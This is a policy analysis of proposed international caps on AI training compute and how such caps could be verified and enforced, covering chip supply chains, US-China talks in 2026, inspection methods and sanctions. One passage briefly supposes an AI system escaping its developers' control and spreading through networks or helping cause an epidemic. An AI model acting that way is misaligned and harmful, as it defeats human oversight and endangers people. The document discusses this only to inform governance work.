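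Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed 10^24 FLOP as a "Moratorium Threshold". Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Miotti then worked at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

His treaty is stricter about existing models. It bans developing, possessing or using systems above the higher threshold, for both civilian and military purposes. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about twenty times that much compute, so the treaty would have required the United States to make OpenAI switch it off. By 2025 many more models exceeded the limit and many more people used them, so a ban on further training had become easier to imagine than a recall of existing models.

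The institutions in Miotti's treaty are weaker. Each state would report its own large concentrations of hardware, and the parties would negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could verify the reports. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The treaty gives neither country a special role and does not deny chips to states that stay out. In these respects it is closer to the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. A group of small states could adopt it among themselves without American or Chinese permission, but it would not slow the companies that worry them.

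### Who controls the chips

A global cap would require the consent of the United States and China, but other governments also control things that frontier developers need.

| What a frontier developer needs | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|
| Designs for AI chips | United States (Nvidia and others) |
| Factories for the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type) |
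| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) and the United States (Micron) |
| Large data centres | United States, then China |

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI computing and the figures date from early 2025, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

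The Dutch government does not treat its consent as automatic. On a visit to Beijing in 2026, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were his country's decision. He also opposed an American bill that would tighten limits on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site citing the South China Morning Post. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, the Netherlands would probably object less to controls that served both countries. But Dutch officials would expect a say in rules on who could buy their country's most valuable export, and the draft gives them no seat on the Council.

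Taiwan's position is more awkward. Any scheme for tracking new chips would have to include its factories, but neither Washington nor Beijing recognises it as a state, and China would object to its signing a treaty as one. Nuclear practice offers a partial solution, since the IAEA inspects nuclear plants in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not a member. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories, but China might try to use it to gain some authority over the island's main industry.

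China also has leverage. It was due to decide late in 2026 whether to keep suspending its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese companies are also trying to build chips without foreign help. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the foreign suppliers' consent will matter for some time. If China succeeds, a cap will depend more on what happens inside China.

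The supply chain gives a few middle powers more influence over AI than any zone member has had over nuclear weapons. The leading AI companies depend on equipment and memory made in the Netherlands and South Korea, while the United States needs nothing from Samoa to build a missile. In theory, these middle powers could start a coalition themselves and refuse to supply any country, including the United States, that did not accept a cap.

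Suppliers that tried to impose a cap would be confronting the United States, which protects them. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American arms. The United States could threaten to withdraw its protection, as it once did with West Germany, so the suppliers are more likely to influence the terms of a cap than to impose one. The Netherlands has so far chosen a milder course, joining China in a statement during Berendsen's visit that supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations.

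### A ban on one use

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A binding version would need the consent of only the nine states that have nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia took part in neither statement.

A ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions is only loosely a "zone", because it covers an activity rather than a territory. Like the treaties on the seabed and outer space, it requires the nuclear powers to give up something they hardly want. No leader is likely to want a machine to make the launch decision, so both governments probably gave up very little in the 2024 agreement. The agreement still has some value if it discourages their armed forces from gradually adopting automation to gain speed.

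Bessent announced a broader understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations on its own. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account was vaguer. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

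The understanding also leaves open what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then approve every attack without really making the decision. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

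A rule of this kind is the easiest to agree on because it restricts so little. The United States and China could both follow it and still train models of any size.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear-weapon-free zone gives outsiders less reason to attack its members. An AI zone could do the same, since an enemy might well bomb a data centre that trained military AI. But a country without data centres would be no safer than its neighbours from an AI system that escaped its developers' control, because such a system could spread through computer networks or help to cause an epidemic.

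For a regional AI zone, nuclear testing is a better parallel than nuclear attack. Pacific island states could not stop French tests by agreeing to a ban among themselves, and France signed the protocols to their treaty only after it had finished testing. Countries forming an AI zone would be asking the leading AI states to stop work that was still under way, most of it in California, Washington state or eastern China.

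The content of the promise would also have to change. A nuclear power that promises not to attack Zambia can keep its word by doing nothing. A government that sincerely promised to keep AI systems under control could still fail because a company in its jurisdiction made a mistake. A useful assurance would therefore commit the government to supervise developers, test models and stop dangerous projects. This would cost more than restraint, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the government was doing enough.

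The zone's guarantor may also supply its chips. A nuclear power that ratifies a protocol provides nothing it could later withhold, whereas the United States can refuse a licence for chips. This could help hold a coalition together, since members who cheated would lose access to valuable technology. But the United States would have most of the leverage. A member that accused it of breaking the cap would be accusing the country that decides whether the member's hospitals and universities can buy chips. Commercial interests would also influence the guarantor's judgement. Trump suggested in November that the United States might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics.

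The difference in timing is probably the most serious. When the zones began, the nuclear powers already had their arsenals, and the protocols let them keep every warhead. A compute cap would require the leading AI states to stop in the middle of a race. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*). Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not limit progress, according to SIA.ru, a Russian news site. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Those are the systems that worry supporters of a cap, but his exception implies supervising particular systems without limiting the scale of training.

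Supporters of a cap reply that breaking a nuclear promise might bring a government some advantage, but if superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, no government would gain by building it in secret. Two governments that believed this would have little temptation to cheat, so a cap might hold even with imperfect inspections. But a government that expected to control superintelligence would also expect to gain enormously by building it first.

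The coalition's prospects therefore depend less on its legal design than on what leaders think the technology will do. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them, but concede that in 2025 it had not. According to VOA, Trump has since called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

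### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a modest reason to talk, but it could still hold if relations worsened because it doesn't require either side to trust the other.

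Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at its end the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where China refers to AI. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

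On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Miotti's treaty had included a hotline between leaders as part of a system for stopping dangerous projects, whereas the American and Chinese channel so far commits neither side to stop anything.

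It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. In a 24 November opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A search in early December found no report that the exchange had happened.

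Competition over chips continued in the meantime. The Commerce Department announced its new export rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to Head Topics. The Chinese account did promise greater cooperation on AI. The two countries would probably have to discuss chips to agree on a cap, since every detailed proposal relies on controlling them.

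Washington's main step at home has been an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which Trump and the heads of six technology firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and has no legal force. It may improve how the companies supervise their own work, but it gives other countries no promise they can rely on.

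None of these arrangements has needed the Senate's approval. A treaty setting a binding cap would need it, and the Senate has yet to vote on six nuclear protocols that would require far less of the United States. An executive agreement would not need Senate approval, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding limits as political support grows. The dialogue and the incident channel would fit that first stage, although neither government has described them as a step towards a cap. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

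## How limits on AI computing could be checked

To check a limit on AI computing, an inspector would have to find out where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone has hidden others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for doing this and concludes that the search for hidden chips is the most likely to fail, because the other two tasks concern chips the inspector already knows about. The search would be harder if a cheat needed only a few chips.

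### How quickly chips reach the limits

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. In a day, 16 of them would perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP

At that rate they would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days. They would reach 10^23, the limit on further training of an existing model, in about six months, and 10^24, the limit on new training, in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for 10^22 and two years for 10^24, because they assume 50 per cent use and a less precise number format in which the H100 works about twice as fast.

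The 16-chip allowance fits the limit on new training fairly well, because few developers would wait years for one model. It fits the limit on further training less well, because the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could exceed that limit in six months, or in about ten weeks under the draft's own assumptions.

Larger groups of chips would reach the limit on new training much sooner:

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% use | Time on the draft's assumptions |
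|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

An inspector would therefore need to find a hidden group of 1,000 chips within a few weeks and a group of 100 within a few months.

### Registration and sales records

Governments could require owners to register their chips and then compare the register with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. This would show who bought the chips, though not necessarily where they are now. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest but that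 roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

Smuggling and informal resale defeat this method, because the last recorded buyer no longer has the chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred hidden groups of 1,000 chips each.

New chips would be much easier to track than existing ones. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. China is building its own supply chain and would have to admit inspectors there too. If every new chip were registered, the stock of hidden chips would stop growing and would lose value as it aged, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few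 years.

Existing chips would take longer to register. The draft's text gives governments 120 days to find every group above the 16-chip limit and move it into a declared facility. But according to its appendix, authorities would need 100 days for groups above 100 chips and two years for the smallest, which seems more realistic.

### Location checks

Response times could also help to prove where a chip is. In a design that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in 2024, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. If a chip registered in Singapore replies too slowly to a server there, it may have been moved.

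A tracking check added to AI chips by a software update would be most useful against private smugglers. An owner could refuse the update or disconnect the chip, and a government with physical control of the chips might be able to break their security. According to Scher and colleagues, the chips in use in late 2025 lacked the necessary tracking software, and mechanisms that could resist a capable state were still two to five years away.

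### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find large data centres without the host government's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers usually remove that heat. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

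Small data centres can be hard to identify in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a data centre that looks like an ordinary building is still hard to identify, and the flights need access to the country's airspace.

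Electricity records could reveal a building that uses far more power than its apparent purpose requires. But many legitimate businesses use power steadily day and night, as an AI data centre does. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some much larger than 10 megawatts. A data centre using 100 kilowatts, the load of about 100 H100 chips, would be one of millions of similar customers. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generator might not appear in the records.

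Both methods are ready to use on large sites whose owners are not hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit at about 10,000 H100s, although this rests on a single analysis of public data and intelligence agencies may do better. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. By the calculation above, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in three days.

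### On-site inspection

Inspectors can recognise a data centre as soon as they enter it. They can then count the chips, check serial numbers, and install cameras and seals. Under the draft, they should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Undeclared sites would require a challenge inspection.

On-site inspection has the most precedent. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and two resident inspectors work at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. But inspectors need to know which building to enter, and a government can refuse or delay access. Access to military sites is especially difficult, and the draft allows less physical access to the most sensitive facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends against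 putting AI data centres in such places for this reason.

Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a chip what it is computing. The draft lets existing models stay in use and forbids only large new training runs, but the same chips can be used for both.

### Checking the declared work

One solution is to repeat some of the work. The operator declares what its chips have run and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector chooses some of these intervals at random, reruns the training on separate computers that both sides trust, and compares the results with the next saved copies. If one declared interval in 20 is false, 60 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one in 100 is false, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance.

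An operator could pass every check of its declared work by reporting its legal work honestly and leaving out the rest. The inspector must therefore also show that the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done, for example by measuring their electricity use. A small amount of secret work could still fall within the margin of error. Repeating the same computation can also produce slightly different results, so a mismatch doesn't always prove cheating.

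A power meter could also show what kind of work the chips are doing. Training repeats the same cycle on chips working in step, so their electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can find this rhythm even when an operator declares that it is only running existing models and hides training within that work. The best evasion method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, although developers would have a strong incentive to find better ways to hide training.

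Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Running a finished model requires little communication between groups, while large training runs require a lot. Better methods of training across distant sites would make this limit less effective.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed these techniques for the research organisation RAND and interviewed 18 experts. They think states could plausibly build several independent verification systems, each sufficient on its own to check large-scale AI, which they define as thousands of chips running for months. But they expect the technical systems to be open to evasion until researchers solve many problems. A government relying on recomputation today could not be confident in the result.

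### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret project needs engineers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Whistleblowers could expose a hidden site, a false declaration or forbidden research. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

A reporting channel for whistleblowers requires no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider it ready to use. It is unclear how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government can threaten potential informants or choose staff for their discretion. A site with 100 chips also needs far fewer workers than one with 100,000, so whistleblowers are least likely at the small sites that satellites also fail to detect.

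### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models in 2024 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their 95 per cent interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, close to the factor of 3 that Scher and colleagues use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly factor at roughly 2 to 6.

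*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, but described the method as quite unreliable. The table shows how long a hundredfold reduction would take at different rates.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Years until it falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
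| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |

If training needed a hundred times less computation, a developer could use 10^22 FLOP to train a model that now takes 10^24. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do in 18 days what now takes them five years. A legal run just under 10^24 FLOP would also produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025.

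Algorithmic progress may reduce the computing needed for small models by less than for large ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the efficiency gain over a decade could be only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. But the draft's lowest limit is 10^22 FLOP, a million times higher, so the smaller estimate offers little reassurance about runs of that size.

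Progress is also uneven. The same research attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the adoption of the transformer design used in current language models. A fixed limit might therefore work for several years and then fail after one discovery.

The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and allows officials to lower the limits. The Director-General could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Lower limits would also require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips, which their methods are worst at detecting. The research restrictions may be even harder to check, because a researcher can work on an idea without a large data centre. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points, although he and his colleagues think that at most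 tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

Nuclear safeguards track physical materials whose danger is known. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which a state might make one bomb. Inspectors aim to detect within about a month if that much unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing.

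Some physicists consider the IAEA's quantities too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that a skilled designer would need much less material. But the minimum needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little from year to year. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous AI system, and the amount falls as methods improve. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to allow for this uncertainty.

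Chips can be counted like fuel rods, but the draft limits the computing they do, which accumulates every day. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards and can be used for another. Laboratories can find traces of uranium and plutonium in dust years later, but a training run need not leave any trace once the operator deletes its records. Confiscating the chips would not undo the violation, because anyone with access to the finished model can copy it as a file.

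Counting new AI chips at the factory could be easier for inspectors than watching every possible source of nuclear material, because many countries have uranium deposits but very few companies can make the most advanced chips. This advantage depends on the chip industry staying as concentrated as it is now.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Even an effective monitoring method may reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it exposes either side to attack. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the governments will keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to prove that the country had disarmed could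 also give its enemies information to use against the government.

A full register of data centres would likewise help both inspectors deciding where to go and an enemy choosing what to bomb or hack. Scher and colleagues argue that one advantage of moving chips into fewer places is that other states could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. A government that distrusts the others therefore has a reason to keep some chips off the register.

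Disclosing the location of a large commercial data centre carries little risk, because companies often announce where they are building. Letting inspectors inside is riskier, because someone with access to training code, data and models could steal a company's most valuable secrets or learn how a military system works. The draft would require developers to show inspectors their code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors could not take copies away.

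If this theory is right, inspection methods that reveal less would make agreement easier. A power meter can show that chips are training a model without revealing the model itself. Baker and colleagues also propose sealed devices that would compare the chips' activity with the operator's declaration and show the inspector only whether the two match. If such devices worked, governments could accept closer monitoring with less risk.

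### When civil and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty of controlling a technology with both civil and military uses depends on how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation, but if the technology is widely integrated, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Cooperation is hardest when both problems occur together.

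The same AI chips can run a customer service program or analyse targets for an air force, and one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry. Inspectors enforcing a ban on military AI would have to examine what customers were doing, which many governments and companies would refuse to allow.

A cap on training avoids part of the difficulty because it applies whatever the training is for. Inspectors would still have to distinguish large training runs from other work, but the research on power use suggests they may be able to do so without reading customers' data. Integration remains a problem because the monitored buildings would still contain many unrelated secrets.

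This advantage of the training cap could also disappear if running an existing model became dangerous, for instance because the model could do much of the research needed to build a better one. Inspectors would then have to tell harmless uses of the same model from harmful ones. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to create this problem, but companies have since released much more capable ones. Scher and colleagues also warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

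### Who would own the tools

Most tools for checking a cap belong to the United States or China, or to companies they can influence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, other members would have to report relevant findings but would not have to help with verification. The draft also requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so either country's inspectors could stop, for example, a Brazilian university from training a medium-sized model.

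The United States and China also have reason to distrust each other's monitoring tools. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, so China would have to trust American hardware if the monitoring were built into the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden access points.

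Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs for security features and having both sides examine the devices that monitor chips from outside. The two sides could also jointly build small computing centres for rerunning declared work. But a published design is useful only if the finished device matches it, and the problem of checking that a manufacturer has added nothing to a modern chip is still unsolved. Power meters are much simpler than chips, and a third country could make them.

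Shared tools would do less to find hidden sites. The test-ban treaty has a global network of monitoring stations whose data go to all its member states. The stations can detect underground explosions because the shock waves travel around the world, but a container of chips produces no such signal. In 1978 France proposed an international agency with its own satellites to monitor arms agreements. A group of UN experts later judged the agency technically feasible, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it and it was never created.

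Commercial satellite images now make part of that idea affordable. Epoch AI used them, along with permits and company documents, to check its catalogue of the largest data centres, and a group of smaller states could do the same. Their access to the images might still depend on a great power. In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped Ukraine from using commercial images from an American government programme. For sites too small to recognise in satellite images, members of an AI zone would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and on whatever American and Chinese intelligence services chose to tell them.

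## How limits on AI could be enforced against weak and strong states

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre cannot close it themselves. Other governments have to make the offending state comply, and a penalty that would work against Malaysia or Kenya might have little effect on the United States or China.

### Denying chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The stated aim was to keep China from using the chips to design weapons, modernise its armed forces and monitor its population. The controls were never meant to enforce a shared limit on AI, so China cannot regain access by complying with one.

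Nvidia first responded by designing the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It could legally sell the H800 to China until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, and it then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue from them.

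On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 matches the H100 in computing power, has more memory, and is about six times as powerful as the H20. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

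In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for the sales, including a cap at half the volume sold to American customers. Few chips seem to have shipped at first. Chinese customs officials reportedly held up imports, and Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from the small quantities Washington had approved. None of these reversals depended on how China was developing AI.

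Smuggling weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

The export controls have slowed China without stopping it, and they fall far short of enforcing a cap. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. The founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, and R1, the model it built on V3, used about four times the computation that the MIRI draft would allow. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States.

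Smaller states are less able to resist limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that limited chip imports by about 120 countries, including Switzerland, Poland and India. None of them had agreed to it. For most, the cap would have been equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. But orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, a hundred times what the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, did not count toward the cap. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would repeal the rule. It announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the same week.

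A coalition that included both China and the United States would have much tighter control over the supply of AI hardware. MIRI argues that if those two and their close allies acted together, no outside country could realistically make the best AI hardware. But a state cut off from new chips could keep using the ones it had for several years, so the cutoff would not stop a training run already under way.

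Denying chips to a state works poorly if that state can retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China then announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within six weeks, both governments had suspended their measures for a year. Denying chips to the United States would be harder still, because it has influence over its foreign suppliers.

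### Sanctions that a veto cannot stop

The Security Council found a way round the veto in July 2015, when it adopted Resolution 2231 to endorse a nuclear deal with Iran. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore the sanctions later, so the resolution made their return the default. This procedure, known as snapback, worked as follows:

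1. A state taking part in the deal notified the Council that another participant was, in its view, significantly failing to keep its commitments. The deal provided for a separate dispute process before this step.
2. The notification started a 30-day countdown.
3. The Council had to vote within that time on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
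4. If the Council failed to adopt the resolution, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions returned automatically at the end of the 30 days.

The United Kingdom or France could therefore use its veto to bring back the sanctions on Iran, and Russia could not use its own to prevent this.

The United States tried to start the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, restored inspectors' access and accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

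On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions, which include an arms embargo and a ban on uranium enrichment, returned on the night of 27 September.

Russia and China refused to accept the result. They argued that the European states had skipped steps in the dispute process and had broken the deal themselves. On 18 October, the day Resolution 2231 was due to expire, they joined Iran in a letter declaring that the resolution had ended. The European Union restored its own sanctions, but the UN relies on each government to apply its measures. Snapback stopped Russia and China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions but could not make them enforce those sanctions, and China buys most of the oil that Iran exports.

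An AI agreement could use a similar rule against a small state. It would work better than the original did against Iran if the United States and China both saw the violation as a threat, since few countries could withstand losing trade with both. The rule would have no sanctions to restore against the United States or China, because the Council has never imposed any on a permanent member. Both countries would also have to accept the procedure in advance.

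The MIRI draft does not include such a rule. Its Executive Council could respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring, making the offender give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending force. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and the treaty's parties would elect the other ten members. If all 15 voted, eight votes would be enough to order a challenge inspection of a data centre in California over American objections. This is fairer to small states, but it gives Washington and Beijing a strong reason not to join, and inspectors still could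 not enter the data centre if the American government kept them out.

### Resuming when the other side cheats

Two rivals can also enforce a cap without a court or council if each threatens to abandon it when the other cheats. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States would resume training too, and China would lose the benefit of American restraint. The United States set a precedent in 2019 when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russian violations. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

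The threat deters only if the other side could catch up in time. The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build AI that matches humans across the board, help to show this. If two states both hold back, each receives 3 units of value, and if both race, each receives 1. If only one races, the state that holds back receives nothing and its rival receives 4. The paper then lowers the 4 to 3 because a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance.

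Suppose a cheat wins *W* if its rival fails to respond in time, and *p* is the chance that the rival notices and catches up. The cheat can then expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *W*. Holding back is at least as good if this is no more than 3, which requires:

*p* ≥ (*W* − 3) / (*W* − 1)

| Value of an uncontested lead (*W*) | Chance of a timely response needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 33% |
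| 10 | 78% |
| 50 | 96% |

The first two rows use the paper's values, and the others are illustrative. A government that thinks an AI lead would be modest has little reason to cheat, but one that expects a lead to bring military dominance would cheat unless it was almost certain its rival would catch up.

There could be little time to respond to a violation. With about 100,000 H100s, a state could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in a month. If the United States noticed such a run in China after a week and had as many chips ready, it would be a week behind, which might not matter. If it noticed only when the model was finished and already speeding up research on its successor, the gap could grow faster than the United States could close it.

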